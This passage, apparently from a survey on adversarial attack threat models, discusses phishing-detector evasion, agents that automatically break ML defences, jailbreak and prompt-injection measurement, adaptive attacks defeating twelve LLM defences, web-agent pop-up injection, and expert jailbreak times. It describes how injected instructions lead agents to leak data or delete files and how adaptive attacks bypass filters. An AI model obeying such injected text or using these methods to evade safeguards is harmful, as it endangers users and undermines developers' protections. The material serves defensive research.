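| Masking | 3 |

The counts add up to 147 because some pages combined several changes. Many of the tricks stop software from reading the company's name in a logo, and phishers have used them for decades. Other pages had misspelled words, such as "Passwrd", or lacked the logo or the name. An attacker could make any of these changes with an image or text editor.

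All 100 pages had made the detector uncertain, but the analysts may still have caught many of them. The counts therefore show which changes make a commercial detector uncertain, but they don't measure how often each change lets a page escape detection.

### Attacks the sample could not contain

Apruzzese and colleagues think these pages are unlikely to come from gradient calculations, but acknowledge they can't prove it. An educated guess and a computed attack can produce similar pages, and the only way to be certain would be to ask the attacker.

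The way they chose the pages is a bigger problem, because both steps favour visible, only partly successful tricks. Biggio and colleagues' attacker looks for the input that a classifier misjudges with the most confidence. A phishing page built this way would get a low score and pass automatically, so it would never reach an analyst or appear among the 9,174. The team also picked the 100 pages by eye, so if a phisher had changed pixels by only a few brightness levels, the page might have looked ordinary and ended up among the 4,500 they discarded.

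The study is good evidence that simple tricks are common, but it doesn't establish an upper limit on the number of gradient attacks. Checking a random sample of pages that the detector had confidently allowed would be more informative. If 1,000 such pages contained no attacks, the true share would probably be below 0.3%. With 300,000 pages a month, that could still mean 900 attacks. Reviewers would also have to find out where each page sends the passwords, since its appearance could mislead them too.

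The "Not Hotdog" examples have the opposite bias, because Gilmer and colleagues found them by searching Twitter for the app's hashtag, and people are more likely to post a picture that fooled the app than one that didn't. They therefore can't be used to estimate a success rate. Some were simply phone photographs of ordinary objects, such as a granola bar and a traffic cone. They show that a person needs no training to fool a classifier if any error will do. A phisher's task is harder because the page must also convince a victim.

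### Counting the attacker's costs

Apruzzese and colleagues argue that a threat model should include costs for both the attacker and the defender. The system's designer first estimates how likely an attack is by comparing what it would earn the attacker with what it would cost them. The designer then combines that likelihood with the expected damage to estimate the risk, and decides whether the risk justifies the cost of a defence.

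Whether a phisher profits from hiring an expert depends on how often the expert's work can be reused. Suppose the phisher earns $200 from each page that gets past a detector. Blurring the logo costs $5 in time and works 30% of the time, for an average profit of $55 per page. A gradient attack works 90% of the time but requires a specialist who charges $500, so using it on one page loses $320 on average. If the phisher can use the specialist's program on 100 pages, the cost per page falls to $5 and the average profit rises to $175.

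Konstantin Berlin, the head of AI at the security company Sophos, doubts that reuse would be easy. In a discussion that Apruzzese and colleagues reproduce, he says the optimisation takes far fewer resources than building a tool that produces varied attacks without recognisable traces. He expects Sophos would block most published attacks within hours if someone used them on a large scale.

Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, and 27% didn't mention cost. Many of the rest overlooked the attacker's time and skill. A 2021 contest shows how much these can matter. Contestants had to edit the code of ten phishing pages, without changing how the pages looked, so that seven detectors each gave every page a phishing probability below 0.1. Four teams succeeded with every page and every detector.

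| Place | Queries | Day of last submission |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 320 | 42 |
| 2nd | 343 | 41 |
| 3rd | 608 | 12 |
| 4th | 9,982 | 42 |

The contest ranked these teams by queries. The winners, two researchers from the security company Kaspersky, relied on detailed knowledge of how web pages work. The third-placed contestant worked alone and finished a month earlier, so his attack may have taken less working time. The dates are only a rough guide, because the winners made their first submission on day 31 and nobody recorded the hours each team spent. The fourth team apparently automated most of its work.

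The winners relied on knowledge of HTML rather than machine learning. An "expert attacker" in phishing may therefore be a different kind of expert from the one in the standard game, who uses the model's parameters to solve an optimisation problem.

### What outsiders can reach

*Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* reports a survey by Kathrin Grosse and colleagues of 271 people who work with AI in industry. They recruited participants between April and July 2023 through social media, online communities and personal contacts, so the sample was not random. Just over half of the participants had models in production.

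About a third (32.8%) said that outsiders could submit inputs to their model and see the outputs, but had no access to its parameters or training data. Another 25.1% gave outsiders no access to any of these. Only 4.1% allowed the combination of access needed for a white-box evasion attack, while 34.6% allowed the combination needed for a black-box one.

The survey also asked how many queries an outsider could make. The table compares the answers with the number of queries needed by 11 published black-box attacks.

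| Number of queries | Systems that allow it | Attacks that need it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Under 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| Over 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – |

Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers are often too generous to the attacker, because few systems have a query limit that matches the number of queries most of the attacks need. The mismatch is smaller than the table suggests, since a system that allows unlimited queries also allows 500. An attack that needs 1,000 queries could run on the systems in the last three rows, about 24% of the sample, and one that needs only a few dozen could run on up to 44%. Transfer attacks may need no queries, only the chance to submit the finished input. A further 7.4% of participants let outsiders submit inputs without seeing the outputs, much as the phishing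 detector does.

### Can a program replace the specialist?

Even if few attackers have the skills to break a defence, others may be able to use software that breaks it. Tramèr and colleagues doubted in 2020 that software could do this, because no single strategy worked on every defence. A language model that reads code and runs experiments might choose a strategy for each defence. Carlini, Rando, Tramèr and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark, *AutoAdvExBench*, to test this.

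They started from almost all of the 612,495 papers posted to a large preprint server over ten years, and used classifiers and manual checks to find 211 varied defences with public code. They could not get most of the code to run within a few hours. The final collection has 51 implementations of defences from 46 papers. A second set contains 24 defences from an online course, whose designers had rewritten them to be easy to analyse.

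The agent is a language model that can edit files and run programs. It receives the defence's code, 1,000 pictures and an ℓ∞ perturbation budget, which is 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. It must return altered versions of the pictures, and a program measures the defended classifier's accuracy on them. The defence counts as broken if that accuracy is less than half the classifier's accuracy on unaltered pictures.

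Even a perfect attacker might not reach 100% by this measure, because some defences may work. Mądry and colleagues' network, for example, had an accuracy of 87.1% on clean inputs and 44.0% under AutoAttack, just above the threshold of 43.6%.

Carlini and colleagues divided the task into four steps. The table shows the number of real defences, out of 51, for which Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest model in their first tests, completed each step.

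| Step | Defences |
|---|---|
| Run the defended classifier correctly | 31 |
| Obtain usable gradients | 22 |
| Attack with a single gradient step | 13 |
| Attack with many steps | 11 |

Of the 40 failures, 20 came at the first step and another 9 before the agent had usable gradients. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an early version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because the agents kept calling functions that version doesn't have. A human specialist would also have to get the old software running, but that work has little to do with how robust the defence is.

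The final version of the paper (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) adds newer models and a combination of several agents. The table includes results from both versions.

| Attacker | Exercise defences broken | Real defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

The exercises are also based on published defences, so much of the gap probably comes from the difficulty of working with real research code. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 did almost equally well on the exercises, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many real defences, so testing only on the exercises would have missed most of this progress. Some of the defences already had published attacks that the models could have seen in training, although giving an agent the attack paper did not noticeably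 help.

Nobody appears to have published scores on this benchmark for models released in 2026, so the 37% is a 2025 result and probably understates what current agents can do.

Automation has advanced since then. In *Claudini* (2026), agents received a library of existing attacks on language models, the results of those attacks and a program for scoring new ones. Without human help, they developed white-box attacks that beat more than 30 existing methods. They did significantly worse without the library, so they still depended on specialists' earlier work. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested ten defences against instructions hidden in the material that an AI agent reads. Five stopped nearly all of a fixed set of attacks on an agent using GPT-4o-mini, an older model, but automated attacks that adapted to the defence succeeded against four of those five.

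People can still find attacks that fixed tests miss. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), human testers succeeded in every scenario, while the fixed attacks succeeded in none.

### Finding, running and reaching

"Expertise" can mean three abilities: finding an attack, running one that someone else has found, and getting the altered input to the target system. The Cylance bypass took skill to find but almost none to run, while blurring a logo takes little skill at either stage. AutoAdvExBench tests whether an agent can find and run an attack, but it gives the agent the defence's code and parameters, so it doesn't measure whether the agent could reach a deployed system.

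Reaching the target can be the hardest part. Apruzzese and colleagues, whose team included an employee of Meta, describe four layers of protection against spam on Facebook:

1. The first looks for signs that a program is acting instead of a person.
2. The second checks whether the account or other access is genuine.
3. The third looks for unusual behaviour, such as posting too quickly.
4. The last examines the content, with classifiers like those that researchers usually attack.

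Someone whose post disappears usually can't tell which layer stopped it. Facebook may delete the post, ban the account, ask the user to prove they are human, or wait before acting. An attacker with a perfect adversarial image would still need a convincing account to post it from. Phishers already have practice with similar work because they have to put pages online and bring victims to them.

### What official frameworks assume

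NIST's 2025 taxonomy describes attackers by their goals, capabilities and knowledge, but has no separate scale for skill, time or money. Its black-box category therefore includes both a specialist who trains a surrogate model and someone who photographs a traffic cone.

ATLAS, a public catalogue run by the American non-profit MITRE, covers more of the attack. It lists the techniques an attacker might use at each stage, including gathering information, acquiring tools and gaining access to a system. Its case studies include demonstrations by researchers as well as real incidents, so their number does not show how common malicious attacks are.

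Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires "high-risk" AI systems to be resilient against outsiders who try to exploit their vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against attacks such as poisoned training data and adversarial examples, and those measures must suit the circumstances and the risks. The article doesn't specify a perturbation budget or how much the attacker knows, so a provider has to choose a threat model and justify it.

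These duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices. A phishing detector would probably not count as high-risk in either group.

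### When a robust model is worth its cost

A provider could meet such a duty by training a robust model or by protecting the system around it. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argue that most companies should choose the second. Their argument uses a comparison like Goodfellow's, with a cost attached to each kind of error. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, z the accuracy that a robust model gives up, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and k the cost of an error under attack relative to an ordinary error. The expected costs per input are

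ordinary model: (1 − p)(1 − A) + kp,

robust model: (1 − p)(1 − A + z) + kp(1 − A + z).

If both kinds of error cost the same (k = 1), the robust model has the lower cost only when z is less than pA. For a model with 95% accuracy that receives 1% attacks, the accuracy loss must be below 0.95 percentage points. The acceptable loss rises to about 8.7 points if an error under attack costs ten times as much, and to about 48 points if it costs a hundred times as much. Raff and colleagues accept that costs can differ this much. For example, a bank may recover a loan it approved by mistake, but not if a fraudster has moved the money abroad.

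The formula favors robust models because it assumes they are as accurate on attacks as on ordinary inputs. Mądry and colleagues' network lost 7.9 points of clean accuracy, from a baseline of 95.2%. If errors on attacks and ordinary inputs are equally harmful, the formula justifies that loss when at least 8.3% of inputs are attacks. Using the network's 44.0% accuracy under AutoAttack instead raises the threshold to about 15%. Newer robust models lose less clean accuracy, which lowers the threshold, though Bunzel still describes the gap as substantial.

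The extra computation needed for training also counts against robust models, but Raff and colleagues may overstate it. They suggest that robust training can easily take 100 to over 1,000 times as much computation. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that adversarial training with ten attack steps takes only nine times as much per iteration.

Raff and colleagues recommend cheaper precautions, such as requiring a credit card to sign up, adding hand-written rules, retraining regularly and checking a random sample of predictions. They reviewed eight well-known cases, mostly from ATLAS, and found robust models most useful when a breach has already exposed the model or its data, or when customers have a copy they can take apart, as with Cylance. They excluded cases in which people used no algorithms, so the review provides little evidence about simple attacks like those on the phishing pages.

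The weak point in this argument is p, the share of inputs that are malicious, because it depends on what an attack costs. In the first AutoAdvExBench tests, an attempt on one defence cost between $0.51 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and $3.74 with OpenAI's o1. At the lower price and a 13% success rate, each broken real defence cost about $4. If cheap attacks raised p from 0.1% to 5%, the acceptable loss of accuracy for a 95% accurate model would rise from about 0.1 to 4.75 points, even if a successful attack cost the company no more than an ordinary error. A company that based its decision on how rare attacks were in 2022 would then have to reconsider it.

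Easier attacks strengthen the case for spending more on security, but not necessarily for adversarial training within a norm ball. The agents in AutoAdvExBench had the code and parameters, which outsiders can get for few of the systems in Grosse and colleagues' survey. Training against changes of 8/255 is not designed to stop a phisher from removing a logo. Operators can use the same agents to test their own defences and see when an attack becomes easy.

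Some tests already measure robustness in dollars. FAR.AI, a research organisation, estimated the cost of making four leading language models reliably help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each failed for under $300, while the testers found no general method for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. Costs can therefore differ greatly between attackers with the same skills and tools, depending on the system they choose.

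## Language models: no input limit and no agreed error

The attacks that FAR.AI priced are jailbreaks, in which the user of a language model finds an input, or steers a whole conversation, to get help that the model's developer has tried to prevent. In a prompt injection, a third party puts instructions into material that the model reads for the user, such as a web page or an email. The model may then delete files or send private data to a stranger. *The Attacker Moves Second* describes jailbreaks as attacks against the model's designer and prompt injections as attacks against the user. The printed signs that redirected a robotic car were also prompt injections.

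### Why there is no ball

In the standard game, the perturbation budget keeps the original label valid, because the right answer depends on the input.

Rando and colleagues point out that jailbreaks lack this dependence. If a developer never wants a model to explain how to build a bomb, the explanation is a failure whatever the user typed. The attacker wins if

H(f(p)) = 1 for some input p,

where f(p) is the model's answer, and H is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for any other. The formula contains no original input x and no label y, so there is nothing to measure a distance from and no label that a limit would protect. In Gilmer and colleagues' terms, p is an unconstrained input.

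If a developer has published a model's parameters, an attacker can change the model as well as the input, by retraining it or deleting parts of it. This threat model would be pointless for an image classifier, since anyone can retrain a classifier to give wrong answers. But a person who wants dangerous information from a language model gains by retraining it, even if it gets worse at everything else.

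Even with no limit on p, not every input that leads to harmful text is an attack. A user who types a harmful passage and asks the model to repeat it learns nothing from the output. Rando and colleagues find no clear standard for which inputs should count as attacks.

Prompt injection has no input limit either, because almost any text an agent reads could contain instructions. But its errors are often much clearer. If the user asked for a summary and the agent emailed a stranger, the attack succeeded.

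### Deciding what counts as harm

The function H is hard to compute. Early studies searched the answer for particular phrases. Most now ask another language model, the judge, whether the answer is harmful. Rando and colleagues call this circular, because the judge has to settle the question that researchers could not define. Many judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if it contains nothing dangerous. Replacing the judge with an ordinary person doesn't solve the problem, since few people can tell whether instructions for a bomb would work.

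Even a small error rate in a judge can badly distort the measured success rate when real successes are rare. Suppose an attacker makes 1,000 attempts and ten of the answers are truly harmful. A judge that recognises nine of the ten and wrongly flags 5% of the other 990 will report about 59 successes. The measured rate is then 5.9% instead of 1%, and most of the flagged answers are harmless. An attack program that uses the judge's verdict as its score may find answers that the judge wrongly flags instead of harmful ones. For this reason, *The Attacker Moves Second* checked all its successful attacks by hand.

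A judge can also make a defence look better than it is. Suppose a developer filters answers with a model very similar to the judge. The filter removes the answers that the judge would have flagged, so the measured attack success rate is close to zero. Harmful answers that both models miss still reach the user, but the measured rate doesn't include them.

*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) adds that developers disagree about what a model should refuse. Some benchmarks count reproducing copyrighted text as a failure, but some developers never trained their models to avoid it, so those models may do it without any attack. An overall robustness score then mixes the effect of attacks with the developer's choice of rules.

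A defence also has to leave the model useful, since a model that refuses every request is safe from jailbreaks but useless. For image classifiers, clean accuracy measures usefulness in one number. People use language models for so many purposes that no single test set can measure how useful they are.

### Searching without a usable slope

An attacker who alters a picture can follow the gradient because brightness can change by small amounts. Text consists of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and an attacker can't change a token slightly. There are also 10¹⁰⁰ possible sequences of 20 tokens with a vocabulary of 100,000. One standard attack program evaluates 256,000 candidates to search for a sequence of that length.

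H has no gradient either, so attack programs optimise a substitute that a computer can calculate. Rando and colleagues describe the resulting search as close to random, and report that the best attacks often come from people. With images, however, a simple program such as PGD, which needs little compute, found worst cases far more reliably than any person could.

Weak attacks make it difficult to tell whether a defence works. In image research, if an attack with an unlimited budget fails, that is a sign of masked gradients. Schwinn and colleagues note that this check doesn't work for language models, where automated attacks often fail even with no limit on the input and no added defence. A failed attack may therefore be due more to a weak search than to a robust model.

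Certificates and the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues also rely on a limit on inputs. Rando and colleagues see little hope of defences with similar foundations when there is no bounded set of inputs and no formal loss.

Attacks on hosted models are also hard to study because the models' owners often change them without announcing it. If an attack works in March and fails in April, a researcher can't tell whether the company retrained the model, added a filter or blocked that particular text. Another team may be unable to reproduce the March result.

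### The case for optimism

Rando and colleagues conclude that the field now studies problems that are harder to define, solve and evaluate than the earlier ones it failed to solve. They also discuss several opposing views.

The results for language models may be untidy because researchers chose a more realistic problem. The norm ball was a known simplification, and researchers could have invented a similar one for text, for instance by letting the attacker add only a prefix of fixed length. They mostly studied attacks that real users could make instead. This is a good explanation of how the difficulty arose, but it doesn't remove the difficulty, since a company still needs a measurement to know whether its new model is safer than the old one.

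Jailbreaks might also be easier to prevent than adversarial images. An image classifier has to recognise guacamole in pictures of guacamole without mistaking a cat for it, whereas a language model only has to avoid certain answers. A defender could look for dangerous content in the answer, or for signs of it inside the network, however the user asked. Rando and colleagues reply that a user can split a dangerous request into individually harmless questions, and that attackers have already got past some defences that look inside the network.

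Schwinn and colleagues are more hopeful about detection. Early detectors for images had to find a faint pattern in the input, and the classifier's output was only a label, which gave no sign of an attack. With a language model, another program can examine the meaning of both the input and the output. Schwinn and colleagues cite strong results from classifiers that do this.

Others argue that a company can use a model that sometimes fails if it adds enough filters and monitoring to make failures rare. Rando and colleagues agree that such systems have protected users, but they object that secrecy and complexity prevent thorough independent tests, which has led to serious breaches in other areas of security.

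Newer models seem harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues accept that this may be true in general but distinguish the average case from the worst case. A model that resists 99 known attacks out of 100 is better than one that resists 50, yet both will comply with an attacker who uses an attack that works. The value of the improvement depends on how hard such an attack is to find, and robust accuracy was not designed to measure that.

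### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

By 2025, most papers on defences for language models tested them with a fixed list of old attacks, or with a general attack program that took no account of the defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* repeats for twelve of these defences what Athalye, Tramèr and their colleagues had done for image classifiers. For each defence, the team chose the attack it thought most likely to work from four kinds:

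- programs that use gradients;
- a language model that learns from reward which inputs work;
- an evolutionary search, in which a language model rewrites promising inputs;
- people, in an online competition with over 500 participants.

The table gives the highest success rate reported for an automated attack on each defence.

| Defence | Method | Adaptive attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks trusted text in the prompt | over 95% |
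| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's task after untrusted text | over 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised safety prompt | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on attacks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on attacks | every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Separate detector | over 90% |
| PIGuard | Separate detector | 71% |
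| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input disrupts a secret task | every case tested |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its actions | 95% |

Fixed attacks had succeeded far less often. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office tasks for agents, their success rate was as low as 1% against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching. The MetaSecAlign paper had reported a rate of 2%. MELON relies partly on the attacker not knowing how it works, but the search still succeeded 76% of the time without that knowledge, compared with 95% with it.

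The three defences that train on attacks failed much as single-step adversarial training had failed on images. Their designers generated a set of attacks and trained the model to resist those attacks. Mądry and colleagues had computed new attacks throughout training, but no known attack on text is fast and reliable enough for this to work as well on language models as it did on images.

The rates don't show which defence is best, because the team used different tests for different defences. PIGuard's 71% could reflect a better detector or an attack search that stopped too early. The rates also don't show how much computing power an attack needs, because the team deliberately gave its attackers a lot of it.

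In a selected set of scenarios, the human competitors succeeded in every one and the search program succeeded in 69%, so the program missed attacks that people could find. The human result combines the efforts of hundreds of people, and a typical person might not do better than the program.

Schwinn and colleagues predicted in early 2025 that few outsiders would re-test defences for language models, because the work takes so much computing and human effort. *The Attacker Moves Second*, published that October, did re-test such defences, but its team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so the prediction may still hold for smaller groups.

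### Web agents

A year later, the results were similar for agents that use websites. For *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), Zhang, Zhong and colleagues built 360 mock web pages, half for each of two kinds of agent. A computer-use agent sees only a screenshot and chooses where to click. A browser-use agent also receives a list of the page's buttons and fields. The agent has an ordinary task, such as finding the cheapest television, and the attacker controls a pop-up on the page. The attack succeeds if the agent downloads a file, types into a false login form or grants a permission before the defence intervenes.

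The adaptive attacker knew how each defence worked but not its parameters, and had ten attempts per page. Its average success rate was 91.87% against ten defences for computer-use agents and 91.99% against eleven for browser-use agents.

Most of these defences failed even before the attacker adapted. With no defence, the fixed attack pages succeeded 92.0% and 89.3% of the time, and most defences left those rates nearly unchanged. Averaged over the defences, the fixed pages succeeded about 78% and 81% of the time. Adapting made the most difference against the few defences that had worked against the fixed pages.

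| Defence | Agent | Fixed pages | Adapted pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| SnapGuard, checks the screenshot | Browser-use | 15.9% | 80.6% |
| SnapGuard | Computer-use | 24.3% | 78.3% |
| ICD, gives the agent examples of caution | Computer-use | 36.9% | 69.8% |
| DeAction, compares each action with the task | Computer-use | 60.9% | 88.3% |
| DeAction | Browser-use | 70.4% | 74.1% |

Several of the same defences stopped nearly all the attacks in an older benchmark, whose pages stated the attacker's aim openly. As with AgentDojo, the low success rate of known attacks did not predict how often new ones would succeed.

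Zhang and colleagues also retrained one detector on their fixed pages. It then stopped all of those pages, but its false alarm rate on harmless pop-ups rose from 1.1% to 38.9% for computer-use agents and to 76.7% for browser-use agents. They don't report how the retrained detector performed against an attacker who adapted to it, so such an attacker may still get past it.

All the main tests used one small open model with eight billion parameters. The adapted pages also worked on two other open models, with average success rates between 84% and 95%, but the larger has 30 billion parameters. The leading commercial agents might do better or worse.

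### How long an expert needs

The companies that run the largest models now use several safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes four layers. First, the company trains the model to refuse. Second, classifiers monitor the model's internal activity and can stop it mid-answer. Third, other programs scan certain conversations and block unsafe output. Fourth, another set of programs looks for suspicious patterns across many conversations. When someone reports a jailbreak, the company reproduces it, makes a change and tests again.

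For language models, the time an attacker needs is often more informative than the success rate, because determined experts have so far always succeeded. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, states that the institute's testers had found a universal jailbreak for every system they examined. A universal jailbreak works on a wide range of harmful requests, which makes it more useful to an attacker than a single harmful answer, because a dangerous project usually requires many answers.

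The institute compared two leading systems released six months apart, using requests about biological misuse. An expert got past the earlier one in ten minutes with a publicly known method. Getting past the later one took over seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new method. The two finished attacks worked about equally well.

The institute's 2026 test of GPT-5.5 concerned cyberattacks. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the testers needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak. It worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied, including those in long agent tasks, as Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* also reports. Six hours is slightly less than the earlier seven, but the tests covered different systems and subjects, so the shorter time doesn't show that safeguards got worse.

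The time needed to jailbreak a model depends heavily on the subject of the request. Davies, who leads the institute's red team, describes in his talk *State of Jailbreaks* one model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Times also varied between companies, from about 30 minutes to five hours. He attributes most of the improvement in robustness to investment in safeguards. Greater capability seems to contribute little. In a public competition, the institute found that a model's score on a science test explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness.

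Davies himself calls expert time a rough metric. It depends on who the expert is, and it leaves out the work machines do. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes the same team using software to send a model thousands of prompts. Seven hours of an expert's attention could therefore involve very different amounts of computation.

OpenAI publishes other measures. It spent over 700,000 GPU hours searching automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither number can be converted into hours of expert work. Nor can FAR.AI's $14,000, because it is the estimated cost for an attacker with little skill who uses FAR.AI's own toolkit. For some models, an expert's help increased the number of universal jailbreaks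 about tenfold.

### A small chance, many times

A low success rate protects a service only if attackers have few attempts. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 1%, an attacker has about a 10% chance of succeeding within ten tries, 50% within 69 and 63% within 100. With p = 0.1%, the attacker needs about 1,000 tries to reach 63%.

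A company can limit the number of attempts, n, as well as the chance that each one succeeds, p. If it closes an account after ten blocked requests, an attacker with a 1% chance per attempt has slightly less than a 10% chance per account, and needs about ten accounts for a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The difficulty of the attack then depends on how easily the attacker can open new accounts, as it does with Debenedetti and colleagues' image filters.

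Real attempts are seldom independent. A model may refuse the same text a hundred times in a row, so repeating it gains nothing. An attacker who learns from each refusal can succeed more often than the formula predicts, though the company can also use each attempt to make the next one harder. The formula also applies to a hundred people who each try once, so a popular service can't rely on individuals giving up early to protect it.

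Repeated attempts can shrink an improvement like the one in OpenAI's figures. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to refuse 41% of requests, and Astra failed to refuse 8.5%. If each try succeeded independently at those rates, ten tries would almost certainly succeed at least once against Sol, and would do so about 59% of the time against Astra. The real chance of getting harmful help should be lower for both models, because refusal is only one of the layers.

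Additional layers reduce p most when they fail on different attacks. Three filters that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss 0.1% if their errors were independent, but still 10% if they all missed the same attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* reports attacks that got past several detectors at once, so multiplying the miss rates would greatly underestimate how often an attacker who adapts gets through.

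### What patching gains and hides

A hosted model is no longer a fixed classifier once its owner responds to attacks, and this can make a successful attack much less valuable. Suppose a jailbreak takes seven hours to find. If the owner blocks it after a month, the attacker has spent about 14 minutes of work for each day of use, compared with seven hours if the owner blocks it after one day. Lowd and Meek's spammers faced the same problem when the filter's owner retrained it often.

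The company can patch only the attacks it notices, so someone who uses a jailbreak rarely and tells nobody may keep using it for a long time. A patch that blocks one wording may leave close variants working. Stricter safeguards also interrupt honest users. OpenAI says the cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as earlier ones, and it lets users who are stopped by mistake retry with a less capable model.

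A developer can do none of this after releasing a model's parameters. The AI Security Institute notes that users can cheaply remove the trained refusals and switch off the surrounding filters, and that the developer can't patch copies on other people's computers. For these models, the classifier is fixed again and the attacker has white-box access.

Outsiders can't check claims about hosted models. After the six-hour jailbreak of GPT-5.5, OpenAI updated its safeguards several times, but The Decoder reports that the AI Security Institute couldn't verify how well the final version worked. The institute tests models in partnership with the companies. Independent researchers have much less access and may not know which version they are testing.

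Safeguards that respond to the user make this harder still. OpenAI has trained Astra so that it can refuse more requests from users the company has flagged as high-risk. A researcher who tries many attacks from one account might be flagged, and would then measure a stricter system than a new user would meet. OpenAI also re-tests Astra against jailbreaks from earlier rounds. This prevents old weaknesses from returning, but only the company can see the list of jailbreaks and the results.

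Secrecy may still be sensible for the company, because a detailed account of each patch would also help attackers. But it means that outsiders, who can show that a system is vulnerable by breaking it, have little means of confirming that it has been getting safer.

### Making the problem measurable again

One proposal is to bring back a limit, such as letting the attacker add at most 20 tokens to a request or change only a certain part of a sentence. Different groups could then compare attacks and defences under the same rule, as they did with the 8/255 limit. But a harmful answer to a long input is just as harmful as one to a short input, so the 20-token limit would only make results comparable. A limit also wouldn't settle who judges the answer.

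Schwinn and colleagues suggest simplifying the attacker's goal instead. A test could check only whether an attack gets a model to use slurs, which a program can detect far more easily than harm in general. They also suggest training a model to withhold a key unless the input contains a particular hidden trigger. The attacker succeeds by obtaining the key, so no judge is needed.

The hidden key also restores a check that was missing for language models. The designers know that some input makes the model reveal the key, so if an attack program fails to find one, the program is too weak and its failure can't be mistaken for robustness. The test therefore measures search methods well, but it gives much weaker evidence of how hard it would be to get dangerous advice from a commercial system, whose safeguards may work quite differently from a planted trigger.

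Schwinn and colleagues recognise this danger. Defences that did well inside a norm ball often failed against changes of colour or weather, and people have found simple rewordings that jailbroke leading models after automated tests had missed them. Schwinn and colleagues therefore present simple tests as an addition to research on real systems. They also ask companies to keep fixed versions of their models available to researchers for a guaranteed period, so that other teams can repeat experiments. This would address the silent updates, though a fixed version wouldn't show how quickly a company responds to a new attack.

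Agent tasks stay closer to the real problem. AgentDojo can measure precisely whether an injected instruction made the agent carry out the attacker's task, and whether the agent still completed the user's task. Zhang and colleagues determine success from web addresses, the agent's actions and the server's records. They also measure three stages separately: whether the agent reached the attacker's page, acted there, and completed the harmful action. A single success rate would not distinguish a defence that stops the agent at the last stage from one that stops it at the first.

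Scoring attacks with a program gives repeatable results, but the program can still measure the wrong thing. Zhang and colleagues' login test counts typing any text into the false form as a success, even if the text is not the user's password. Such tests also depend on simulated websites and tools, which take a lot of work to extend. They suit prompt injection much better than jailbreaks, because a server log can show that an agent sent a file but not whether a set of instructions would help someone build a weapon.

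Rando and colleagues would accept either kind of work if its purpose is clear. A paper that demonstrates a dangerous weakness in a real product can be valuable without a precise definition of harm. A paper meant to advance the science of robustness should study a problem defined formally enough for others to measure progress on it. By that standard, the hidden key is a reasonable test for a new attack algorithm. A company deciding whether to let an agent read its email would learn more from simulated tasks that use the company's own tools and include an attacker who knows its defences.
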